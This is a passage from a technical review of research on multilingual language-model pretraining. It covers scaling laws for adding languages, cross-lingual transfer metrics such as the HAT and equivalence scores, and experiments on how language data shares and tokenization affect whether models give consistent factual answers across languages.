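By the same reasoning, the text per language must change by a factor of r^(ψ/β), and the total text by r times that factor. Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. These figures imply that φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β about −0.27. A summary of the study, also titled *ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), gives the figures for twice as many languages. The last row below extends the calculation to the full range of the experiments.

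| Number of languages | Model size | Text per language | Total text | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | × 1.18 | × 0.83 | × 1.66 | × 2.0 |
| 4 to 16 | × 1.40 | × 0.69 | × 2.74 | × 3.8 |
| 4 to 50 | × 1.85 | × 0.50 | × 6.3 | × 11.6 |

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on four languages would need about 7.4 billion parameters to do equally well in 50 languages. Most of the extra computation would go into training on text in the new languages rather than into making the model larger.

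The calculation is too optimistic for low-resource languages because it assumes that enough text exists to give every language an equal share, and it ignores the diminishing value of training on the same text repeatedly. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili. These runs also used equal shares, so they cannot show how unequal shares affect a model. Later experiments with models of 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters tested this.

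The calculation also assumes that model size and the amount of training text are balanced to minimize computation. Developers often train small models on far more text than this balance requires, because small models take less computation to run. The text term is then small, and the size term accounts for most of the removable error. Quadrupling the number of languages without enlarging the model multiplies the size term by 1.16. If the size term already made up more than 86% of the removable error, the law implies that no amount of extra text could bring the error back to its previous level.

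### More parameters without more computation

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a shortage of parameters causes much of the curse. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative versions of some of its parts, called experts. In this study, the model used one expert for each token, so adding experts added parameters with almost no extra computation per token.

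Dag and colleagues compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, after both had trained on equal amounts of text in each of the 12 shared languages. Training on 200 languages raised the average error in those 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models, 0.032 in models with 16 experts, and 0.014 in models with 32. When they repeated the comparison at one model size with different random starting points, using 32 experts removed 66% to 84% of the increase in error.

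The penalty also depended on how long training lasted. In the main experiment's largest models, which use 590 million parameters per token, training on 200 languages gave a lower error than training on 12 at first, but a higher error later. This fits the ATLAS law, in which the most important factor shifts from transfer to parameters as text goes from scarce to plentiful.

A multilingual model can keep the same average error while getting worse in many languages. Dag and colleagues calculated how much more computation one 50-language model would need to expand to 200 languages. With 1.92 times the computation, the average error in the original 50 languages returned to its earlier level, but 32 of them were still worse than before. Bringing all 50 back took 2.32 times the computation. A developer who used the ATLAS law to preserve average quality could therefore harm particular languages without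 noticing, although Longpre and colleagues found similar exponents when they fitted the law to eight languages separately.

The ATLAS law was also less accurate outside the runs that produced it. When Dag and colleagues refitted it to their own data, its prediction errors for new configurations were nearly three times as large as those of their law, partly because ATLAS has no term for the number of experts.

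### Which languages help each other

The number of languages is a crude measure, since Spanish probably helps a model learn Portuguese more than Japanese does. Longpre and colleagues measured this by training models with 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages, half the text in each. Their bilingual transfer score is

score = (2d − b) / d

where d is the 42 billion tokens that a monolingual model received in the target language, and b is the total number of tokens that the bilingual model needs to reach the same error. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the score is 0 and the partner language made no difference. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

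The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both are negative, so a second language usually slowed learning even when it shared a script. By the formula, the model needed about 12% more text in the target language when the scripts matched and 20% more when they differed. The pairs that helped each other were mostly close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13.

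How much one language helped another did not predict how much the second helped the first, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but the effects between Chinese and Persian were very uneven.

The results for low-resource languages are less certain. Longpre and colleagues trained bilingual models only for pairs among ten well-supported languages, including English and Hindi. They estimated the scores for other pairs by training a multilingual model further on one language and measuring how its error changed in the others. The estimates closely matched the scores for the measured pairs, but those pairs include no low-resource language. The finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language therefore rests on extrapolation.

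Text in other languages clearly affects how well a model learns a language. Longpre and colleagues could explain 70% of the variation in a model's error from the amount of text in the target language alone. Adding the amount of text in all other languages raised this to 98%. For language mixtures not used to fit the formula, the same addition raised the figure only from 64% to 66%, but giving each of the most common partner languages its own weight raised it to 82%. A language's token count is a poor guide to how well a model learns it unless you also know which other languages the model learned.

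Badly matched languages also did less harm in larger models. English interfered with Chinese in small models, but the interference shrank toward zero as the models grew. Helpful pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, improved only modestly with size.

### The hardness-adjusted transfer score

The ATLAS results concern errors in predicting text, so they don't show whether small models also fail to carry their ability to answer questions over from English to other languages. The usual measures of this transfer can mislead. When a model gets better in English, its accuracy in other languages rises even if transfer stays the same, and the gap between English and those languages can widen.

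The measure with which Bajpai and colleagues adjust for this is the hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score. They ask each question ten times in the source language and ten times in each of the others. The pass rate s is the share of correct answers in the source language, and t is the average share in the other languages. The score is

HAT = 2 ∫₀¹ E[t | s] ds

E[t | s] is the average of t over questions with a given s. The integral weights every level of difficulty equally, regardless of how many easy or hard questions there are. With perfect transfer, t equals s and the integral is ½, so doubling it gives a score of 1, or 100%.

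In practice, Bajpai and colleagues fit a straight line, t = m·s, and the slope m is the score. An invented example with four questions shows why this changes the comparison between models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates in English | 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 |
| Pass rates in other languages | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Accuracy in English | 37.5% | 87.5% |
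| Accuracy in other languages | 30% | 70% |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 17.5 points |
| *ECLeKTic* transfer score | 67% | 74% |
| HAT score | 80 | 80 |

Both models' pass rates in other languages are four fifths of their English pass rates. The smaller model is less accurate in every language because it can answer fewer of the questions in English. The larger model looks worse at transfer when measured by the gap between its English pass rate and its pass rate in other languages, but better when measured by the *ECLeKTic* score.

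### Do small models transfer badly?

Much the same thing happens with real models. Bajpai and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of 588 multiple-choice academic questions in English and 28 other languages:

| Version of Gemma 3 | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in other languages (%) | Gap (points) | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16.9 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 58.4 |
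| 4B | 28.2 | 24.6 | 3.6 | 67.5 |
| 12B | 41.9 | 34.9 | 7.0 | 71.6 |
| 27B | 45.8 | 39.4 | 6.4 | 77.2 |

The gap more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, even though transfer improved. Accuracy in other languages nearly tripled, while the HAT score, which measures transfer, rose by only about a third. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from larger models answering the questions better in general.

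The other two tests were *ECLeKTic* and a corrected version of MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. These are the HAT scores of some of the 20 models on all three:

| Model | Academic questions | *ECLeKTic* | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 58.4 | 48.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.5 | 56.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.3 | 56.5 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.2 | 63.8 | 95.3 |
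| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.9 | 80.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6 | 82.2 | 97.4 |

Bajpai and colleagues conclude that transfer in small models "is not broken". This is reasonable for the two 4B models, which keep more than half of their source-language performance on obscure facts and about four fifths on mathematics. It is generous for Gemma 3 1B, which solved about 51% of the mathematics problems in English but only 26% in the other languages. On mathematics, the ordinary gap was a reliable measure, shrinking from 24.7 points in the 1B model to 4.1 in the 27B model as the HAT score doubled.

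Size mattered less for OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. On *ECLeKTic*, the 120-billion-parameter model answered 25.4% of the translated questions correctly, compared with 18.0% for the 20-billion-parameter model. Their HAT scores, 82.2 and 80.1, are too close to distinguish. The original *ECLeKTic* transfer score was 61.0 for the larger model and 53.5 for the smaller one, which would have suggested real progress. Guo and colleagues used that kind of score when they found that larger models transfer new facts better, with diminishing gains. Part of the improvement they measured may therefore also reflect higher accuracy in the source language.

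How developers train a model can matter more than its size. Gemma 3 27B was about as accurate as GPT-OSS 20B on the translated *ECLeKTic* questions, but its HAT score was 16 points lower. One likely reason is that the GPT-OSS models reason before they answer. Turning off reasoning in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its HAT score on the same test from 81.7 to 60.4.

The scores of the smallest models are also the least certain. Gemma 3 1B's *ECLeKTic* score has a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 61, because it answered so few questions correctly. On multiple-choice questions with ten options, the model scored 16.9% in English, not far above the 10% or so expected from guessing. A model that favours one letter would get the same questions right in every language, which would raise its HAT score without any transfer of knowledge.

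Ten attempts also give only a rough pass rate, which can lower the score of a model that is rarely right. Bajpai and colleagues checked this on Gemma 3 4B with 5 and 20 attempts. No score changed by more than about three points, but they did not report the same check for the 1B model.

For low-resource languages, the main weakness of the HAT score is that it averages over all the target languages. The academic questions cover Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, but a model could do badly in all three and still score well if it did well in the other 25. In mathematics, accuracy in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali followed English accuracy less closely than accuracy in other languages did.

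The HAT score also counts only correct answers. Gemma 3 4B got about 72% of the academic questions wrong in English and 75% wrong in the other languages, and the score does not show whether its wrong answers were the same across languages. A small model can therefore transfer much of its knowledge between languages and still give different answers to most questions when the language changes.

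## Whether unequal language shares cause the inconsistency

A model could perform worse in a language with a small share of the training data because it is trained on too little text in that language, or because the language competes with English for the shared parameters. If too little text is the problem for Tamil, developers need more Tamil text and can keep all their English, but if competition is the problem, removing English text would improve the model's Tamil without any new text.

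Researchers cannot separate the effects of scarcity and competition by comparing languages within one ordinary model, because a language with a small share usually also has few tokens. To separate them, researchers have to change the corpus and train new models. This is expensive, so much of the evidence comes from very small models or from models that already exist.

### How often a fact appears in the corpus

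Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose mostly English training corpus anyone can search. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. They tested saved copies of the model from different points in its training, up to 1.7 trillion tokens.

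The model was more likely to know a fact that appeared in more documents. At the last of these points, the logarithm of the document count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The pattern was already there after about 125 billion tokens. The model also learned most of its English facts early, reaching about 80% accuracy after 209 billion tokens and then improving little.

The correlation describes averages over many facts and is much less informative about any single one. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict each answer from its document count alone, using the cut-off that worked best in each language. Their published counts allow a comparison with a cruder method, which always guesses the more common outcome (for example, "right" in English and "wrong" in Arabic):

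| Language | Predicted correctly from document counts (%) | Predicted correctly by always guessing the more common outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Chinese | 74.6 | 73.7 |
| French | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Spanish | 58.5 | 53.3 |

In Arabic, the best cut-off was 3,485 documents. Only one fact reached it, but the model answered 210 of the Arabic questions correctly. Liu and colleagues attribute the other 209 correct answers mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts appear more often. They found that the model's representations of these questions were closer to those of the English versions than was the case for rare facts it got wrong. But these correct answers were concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so the model probably guessed some of them.

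Consistency with English closely followed each language's own accuracy throughout training, because the model nearly always got a fact right in English if it got it right in another language. The measure partly guarantees this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of a direct link between rare facts and inconsistent answers than it seems. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap in correct answers, which, unlike RankC, depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time in English and 20% in Arabic cannot score above 25%, even if it also gets right in English every fact it gets right in Arabic.

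Differences in writing systems also make it harder to isolate the effect of language shares. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving very early, while accuracy in Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. Accuracy also stopped improving early in Greek, which is distantly related to English but has its own alphabet, but continued to improve in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet.

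All of this evidence is correlational. Famous facts tend to be common in every language, so a correct Arabic answer about France could come from Arabic text, English text, or the question being easy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the causes would require controlled changes to the corpus.

#### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, made such changes. They took a model of 572 million parameters that had learned from English and computer code, and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some of the earlier material mixed in to limit forgetting. They then repeated this with certain sentences missing from the Persian text, and tested each model on 500 facts. Each question had five similar candidate answers. The last column gives RankC between English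 and Persian, which Oji and colleagues calculated as a rank correlation with a maximum of 100:

| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Persian tokens removed (%) | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in Persian (%) | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.6 | 46.6 | 24.8 |
| Those naming both the subject and the answer | 0.6 | 52.8 | 40.0 | 21.8 |
| All those naming the subject | 8.5 | 51.6 | 32.4 | 14.6 |
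| Random sentences about other things | 7.8 | 54.2 | 47.2 | 25.6 |

Removing every mention of the people and places in question from the Persian text lowered both accuracy in Persian and agreement with English, while removing a similar amount of unrelated Persian text lowered neither. This is the clearest evidence that a lack of text in one language can cause inconsistent answers. The drops came from losing Persian sentences about those people and places, not from having slightly less Persian overall.

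English text only partly made up for the missing sentences, mostly for subjects that are prominent in English. Of the facts the model knew in English, it also answered 41.5% correctly in Persian when the subject was internationally known, but only 25.0% when the subject was specific to the Persian-speaking world. The Persian-specific subjects appeared a median of 284 times in the English corpus, compared with about 196,000 times for the internationally known ones.

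The experiment provides little evidence about competition between languages, because the balance between English and Persian hardly changed. The 8% cut is also tiny compared with the gap between the amounts of English and Tamil text on the web. A model trained on a hundredth of the Persian text might struggle to interpret the questions at all.

### More English, with and without less of everything else

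*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, by Foroutan and colleagues, describes an experiment that does separate scarcity from competition. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages, and raised the share of English in two ways. With a fixed total of about 100 billion tokens, added English replaced text in the other languages. With a fixed 90 billion or so tokens of non-English text, the English came on top. Swahili shows the difference:

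| English share (%) | Swahili share, both designs (%) | Swahili tokens with a fixed total (millions) | Swahili tokens with fixed non-English text (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 897 | 1,005 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 672 | 996 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 431 | 1,005 |

Swahili's share falls by the same amount in both designs, but only the fixed total takes away Swahili text.

Within the range tested, the average error in the non-English languages depended on how much text they had, and a larger share of English did no visible harm by itself. When the total number of tokens was fixed, the error stayed roughly level until English reached about 40% of the corpus and was clearly higher from 50% onward. When the amount of non-English text was fixed, the error hardly changed as the amount of English grew sixfold. Both model sizes showed the same pattern.

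This is good evidence for scarcity, but it doesn't rule out competition in real corpora. When Foroutan and colleagues held non-English text constant, they went no higher than 60% English, whereas Llama 2's corpus was nearly 90% English. They also evened out the other languages by sampling each in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power 1/3.3, so a language with a thousand times as much text as another received only about eight times as many tokens. Even at 60% English, the rarest language, Haitian Creole, had about one token for every 190 in English, compared with one for every 6,500 for Irish in the MrBERT corpus.

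Total training also doubled as the English data grew, from 112 billion tokens to 224 billion. Transfer from the extra English could therefore have offset some competition, keeping the error level. Longpre and colleagues found both effects in their scaling law. The result is also an average over 29 languages, so some could have got worse while others improved.

Foroutan and colleagues also ran ten standard tests of reading, reasoning and knowledge. Training on more English did not lower scores in the other languages, even when the total amount of training data was fixed. This is weak evidence, because models this small do poorly on such tests. In a related experiment, a 3B model trained on data that was 40% English answered only about 31% of four-option academic questions correctly in English, where guessing would give 25%.

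#### Which language dominates, and when

To test whether competition depends on which language is dominant, Foroutan and colleagues trained 1.1B models on Slavic languages and other languages written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or an equal mix of the two as the pivot language. English and Russian worked about equally well when the pivot made up no more than half of the corpus. From 60% onward, the other languages had slightly lower error with Russian as the pivot, even though they had about 10% less text of their own than with English. Similarity to the dominant language therefore probably matters when text is scarce.

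The mix of English and Russian gave the lowest error, which Foroutan and colleagues attribute to English having broad coverage and Russian being closer to the other languages. But the mix may have done best simply because it left more text in the other languages. When English was the pivot, Russian remained in the corpus as an ordinary language and took up space, and the same was true of English when Russian was the pivot. At a pivot share of 50%, the model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens of Ukrainian with English as the pivot, 4.2 billion with Russian, and 5.7 billion with the mix.

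The order in which languages were introduced during training made little difference to the final error. Foroutan and colleagues compared 3B models trained on all languages throughout with models that spent the first quarter of training on English alone, or on English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. In another version, English came first, then the other three, then everything else. Each time new languages were introduced, the error in the earlier ones rose for a while. By the end, the average error in the remaining languages was about the same in every version, so the early dominance of English did them no lasting damage.

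### Two copies of English

Real languages differ in grammar, script and subject matter as well as in amount of text. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) removed these other differences by using two copies of English. They duplicated every token in the vocabulary, so "cat" might be token 500 in copy A and token 50,500 in copy B, and assigned each passage of text at random to one of the copies. The copies have identical grammar and meaning, but the model isn't told that the two tokens for "cat" are equivalent.

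The main model had 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary, and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. Schäfer and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average error per token, so lower is better. They also calculated its token efficiency:

token efficiency = tokens a single-language model needs for the same perplexity ÷ tokens the model received in that language

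A value above 1 means that the other language helped, and a value below 1 means that it got in the way.

| Training mix | Tokens in copy B (millions) | Perplexity in copy A | Perplexity in copy B | Token efficiency in copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy B alone | 120 | – | 48.4 | 1 |
| Copy B alone | 600 | – | 25.3 | 1 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 600 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 120 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |

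With equal shares, the model did slightly worse in each copy than a model trained on that copy alone, despite seeing another 600 million tokens of the same language. With a 90/10 split, the model read only 120 million tokens of copy B, the rarer one, but did as well in it as a single-language model trained on about 250 million, so the dominant copy made the rarer copy's text about twice as effective for training.

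Copy B's perplexity was still worse with a tenth of the tokens (32.8) than with half of them (26.1), so imbalance was not better for it overall. But the benefit of imbalance grew with scale. When Schäfer and colleagues trained on four times as much text, or used a model with about 300 million parameters, the 90/10 split did better than the equal split in both copies.

Another comparison separates the effect of a dominant language from the effect of having more text. Schäfer and colleagues also trained a model on ten equal copies of English, each with 120 million tokens. Perplexity in each copy was about 36, compared with 48.4 when a model trained on 120 million tokens alone and 32.8 when it trained on them alongside one dominant copy. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding text in other copies, and a smaller part from putting all the added text in one copy. When they gave one of the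 ten copies half of the corpus, perplexity in the rarer copies fell to about 33, even though each now had only 67 million tokens.

This is probably because a model with plenty of text in both copies can learn each one separately, while a model with little text in one gains more from reusing what it learned in the other. Consistent with this explanation, the representations of twin tokens had a similarity of 0.28 with the 90/10 split and 0.02 with equal shares, on a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated. The parameter updates from equivalent passages were also more alike with the 90/10 split, at 0.53 compared with 0.07.

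#### English and French

The effect was much weaker in real languages. When French made up 10% of the text, its token efficiency was 1.05 if the two languages had separate vocabularies, and 1.27 if they shared tokens for identical pieces of words. With equal shares, the figures were 0.82 and 0.88. French text was therefore again more valuable when French was rare, but the advantage was small. With longer training, the token efficiency of the rarer language fell below 1 and approached the value for equal shares. A larger model raised it again.

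The internal evidence also disappeared, since the model's representations of English sentences and their French translations were no more alike with unequal shares than with equal ones. Schäfer and colleagues are right to call the result inconclusive. When French was rare, it may have benefited because a language with little text gains from almost any additional data, rather than because the dominance of English made the model share more between the languages.

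They also tried to get the benefit of imbalance without leaving either language short of text, by making 90% of the text one language in the first half of training and 90% the other in the second. With three times the usual amount of text, this schedule improved performance on both copies of English compared with an even mix. It did not help with English and French, and it made performance on both languages worse when they shared a vocabulary.

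#### What equal shares leave unsolved

The drawback of equal shares, at least, also appears with two real languages, not only with copies of English. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports that 87-million-parameter models trained on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia learned English less efficiently than models trained on English alone. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues found that models trained on equal amounts of two languages still store facts largely separately for each language.

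Language imbalance therefore cannot be the only cause of inconsistent answers. If it were, a model trained on equal shares of two languages should be able to use a fact learned in one when answering in the other.

### From prediction error to consistent answers

Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to whether its answers give the same facts in two languages. Much of the prediction error on ordinary text comes from grammar, style and word choice, so a model could lose the ability to name a company's founder and its average error would hardly change.

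Facts may also be more sensitive to their share of the data than text in general is. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with other text. The training needed to learn the biographies grew exponentially or faster as their share shrank, and at low shares longer training barely helped. If only the number of repetitions mattered, halving the share would have just doubled the training needed. The rest of the corpus seems to have crowded out the rare facts. However, the biographies were all in one language, and the other text could not have taught the model the same invented facts. In a multilingual corpus, English text may teach a model facts that are rare in Swahili text.

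A model can also change internally while its error stays the same. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with bilingual models that had received the same amount of English training, and found that the second language affected how the bilingual models represented English. These effects may or may not change the models' answers.

Schäfer and colleagues came closer to testing whether abilities transfer. They trained their models further on language-understanding tasks in copy A of English, then tested them on the same tasks in copy B. Models that had learned from more unequal shares did better. But the tasks did not test whether the models gave the same facts in both copies, and Schäfer and colleagues did not report an equivalent test for French.

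No known pretraining study varies the shares of real languages and directly measures the consistency of factual answers. Oji and colleagues measured consistency but changed which facts appeared. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) varied the proportions of English and Spanish in models with 124 million parameters, but it measured semantic knowledge, grammar and perplexity.

Researchers could run the missing experiment by training models as Foroutan and colleagues did, with a constant amount of Swahili and increasing amounts of English, and asking each model the same factual questions in both languages. RankC would measure agreement better than the overlap in correct answers, which would fall if the extra English merely taught the model more facts in English. Agreement should stay about level if the scarcity of Swahili is the whole problem, and fall if English crowds out facts learned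 in Swahili. It could rise if real languages behave like Schäfer and colleagues' copies of English.

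## Why a fact learned in one language may not be recalled in another

A model can store facts from two languages separately even when the languages have equal shares of the training text. Two groups of researchers investigated why by training models on invented facts. This let them control how often each fact appeared in the training text and in which language, which is impossible with facts already on the web. Blum, Filipova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained tiny models on artificial languages to find out when they separate languages. Gaber and colleagues mixed invented facts into real text in English, Arabic and Russian, and measured how much training on a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it in another.

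### Tiny models and artificial languages

Blum and colleagues invented about 1,000 people and gave each a birthplace, a birth year, a place of death and a year of death. They then made two languages, each a set of sentence templates built from random tokens. In one language, the sentence stating one person's birthplace is "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield". In the other, it is "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield". The two sentences share only the tokens for the person's name and the city, Sheffield.

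The models had about 2 million parameters and were trained on equal amounts of the two languages. Some births and deaths appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. To test a model, the researchers gave it a sentence without the last word and checked whether it could supply that word. They used sentence patterns that the model had not seen with the fact being tested.

Most models recalled the facts almost perfectly in the language of training, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from about 40% to 100%. This accuracy depended heavily on how many events appeared in both languages. A model could recall the remaining facts perfectly in either language when 30% of events appeared in both, but often failed when only 8% did. The total number of training examples stayed the same, and no example contained both languages, so the models never saw a sentence next to its translation.

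Even with no events in common, some facts carried over:

| Fact | Possible answers | Correct in the other language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 20 | 99 |
| Year of death | 30 | 55 |
| City of birth or death | 100 | about 9 |

#### When a model separates languages

Blum and colleagues attribute these differences to two properties of a sentence's language. The language is *informative* if knowing it helps predict the answer, and *extractable* if the model can easily recognise it from the tokens. When the language is both, the model learns early to represent it strongly, and ends up representing facts in the two languages separately.

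They measure both properties as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a language L and an answer A, it is

I(L; A) = Σ p(l, a) × log₂ [ p(l, a) / (p(l) × p(a)) ]

where p(l, a) is the share of examples that are in language l and have answer a. Suppose there are only two cities, Bern and Stuttgart. Three quarters of the births in the first language are in Bern, and three quarters of those in the second are in Stuttgart. A model that knows nothing about a person can guess the city correctly half the time, or three quarters of the time if it uses the language. The mutual information is 0.19 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. If both cities were equally common in both languages, it would be zero.

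Real text has the same property, since Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than English text does. In the artificial data, it arose by chance. With 1,000 people and 100 cities, about ten people are born in each city, and a random split of ten people between two languages typically misses an even split by about 16 percentage points. About fifty people share each birth year, so their split typically misses by only 7 points. Language is therefore a better clue to the city than to the year, which probably explains much of the difference in the table.

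The two languages separate early in training. After about 280 training steps, the models represented all statements about cities similarly. By about 560 steps, a model with few shared events had begun to group them by language. By 1,100 steps, it represented a death in Bern more like a death in Stuttgart described in the same language than like a death in Bern described in the other language. This is probably because a model first lowers its error by guessing common answers, and the language of a statement improves those guesses. By the time the model learns facts about individual people, it already treats the two languages differently.

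Blum and colleagues tested this by varying how informative the language was about the answer. They started with a dataset split equally between the two languages, with little or no overlap in events. In a "balanced" version, they added new events so that each city and year appeared about equally often in both languages. In an "imbalanced" version, the language remained a strong clue to the answer. Models trained on the balanced version separated the languages less and recalled more facts across them. "Imbalanced" here refers to which cities and years occur in which language, not to unequal amounts of text.

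#### The language unification score

To measure separation inside a model, Blum and colleagues compare its representations just before it gives the answer. For each example, they calculate

average similarity to the same fact in the other language ÷ average similarity to the same fact in the same language

and the language unification score is the average of this ratio over all examples. If statements of a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.4 across languages, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language alters the representation no more than rewording the sentence does.

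The score correlated with accuracy across languages at more than 0.95. However, an untrained model also scores about 1, because its representations do not yet depend on the language. The researchers therefore multiply the score by accuracy in the training language when choosing between saved copies of a model.

#### Hiding the language from the model

The tokenizer affects how easily a model can recognise a language. In the main experiments, every word was one token and the two languages shared only names and answers, so any other word was enough to identify the language. Blum and colleagues then switched to a tokenizer that splits text into single characters, and compared two versions of the same sentences, one with both languages in lower case and one with the second language in capitals.

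Models trained on the lower-case version were consistently more accurate across languages with the same share of events in common. This is a clean test because the facts and their frequencies were identical. Adding more sentence patterns, which also makes a language harder to recognise, improved transfer substantially, but training for ten times as long or adding ten times as many events did not.

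This could explain why script often matters more than how closely two languages are related. A single Greek letter identifies Greek, while many Turkish letter sequences could also occur in English. Blum and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The share of tokens a language had in common with English correlated with consistency at 0.69 on average, ranging from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. But when the facts came from Japanese or Chinese instead of English, token overlap explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

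The artificial languages leave out most of what makes real languages differ. They have no grammar, and every name and answer is spelled the same in both languages. The models were also very small, although making them ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

### Invented facts in real text

Gaber and colleagues worked with models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They generated 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". For each fact, they produced 200 to 300 short texts per language, including advertisements, news items and forum replies. They scattered these through ordinary training text, half in English and half in Arabic or Russian.

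Each fact appeared in the training data about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, with 128 facts for each of the 16 combinations of counts. The model then answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in both languages. Arabic and Russian texts spelled the invented names in their own scripts, so the names shared no tokens with the English versions.

#### The cross-lingual equivalence score

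The cross-lingual equivalence score measures how much reading a fact in language B is worth for answering in language A, compared with reading it in A. Gaber and colleagues fit a linear regression over all the facts:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model read the fact in each language. β_A and β_B are the average gains in accuracy per reading, and α is a constant. The score is

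equivalence from B to A = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in A or B is equally useful, and 0% means that reading it in B does not help in A. The score for a pair of languages is the average of both directions.

In the 360-million-parameter English–Arabic model, each English reading raised accuracy in English by 0.000490, and each Arabic reading raised it by 0.00000312. A thousand English readings were therefore worth 49 percentage points, and a thousand Arabic readings about 0.3. The score from Arabic to English is

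100 × 0.00000312 / 0.000490 = 0.64%

Averaging both directions gave 0.9%. The scores for the other models were also low:

| Languages | Parameters | Equivalence score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 |
| Two copies of English | 360 million | −2.6 |
| Two copies of English | 7 billion | −1.5 |

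The negative scores come from random variation and mean no measurable transfer. The same variation makes the small positive scores uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and each score comes from a single training run. The rise to 5.9% in the larger model is therefore weak evidence that size helps.

A straight line also fits the results imperfectly, because accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred readings and levels off at around 1,000. Gaber and colleagues tried a curve that allows for this:

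accuracy in A = a × log(N_A + w × N_B + 1) + b

Here, w is the number of readings in A that have the same effect as one reading in B, and a and b set the shape of the curve. For English and Arabic, w was 0.15% in the smaller model and 0.09% in the larger one, so the larger model's apparent advantage disappeared. The curve fits better than the straight line, but Gaber and colleagues prefer the line because a and b can partly compensate for a wrong value of w.

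### Separate tokens are enough to keep facts apart

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar and subject matter, any of which might block transfer. Gaber and colleagues removed these differences by training on two copies of English with separate tokens, as Schäfer and colleagues did in their study of unequal shares. When the two copies had equal shares, facts did not transfer between them (a score of −0.1%), even when both contained the same ordinary documents.

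The model learned much the same arrangement of words in both copies but did not link each word to its counterpart. The embeddings of matching tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent them as they enter the model, had a similarity of only 0.012. After the researchers fitted one mathematical transformation to most of the vocabulary, the similarity of the remaining pairs rose to 0.56.

Training does little to make a model link two copies of a language that share no tokens. No passage mixes the copies, so the model can predict every passage well by learning each copy separately, which uses up parameters. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* reports experiments that trained models of about 1 million to 1 billion parameters on up to eight copies of English. More copies slowed learning and raised the final error. One 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many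 steps to reach a given error with eight copies as with one.

#### How much sharing is needed

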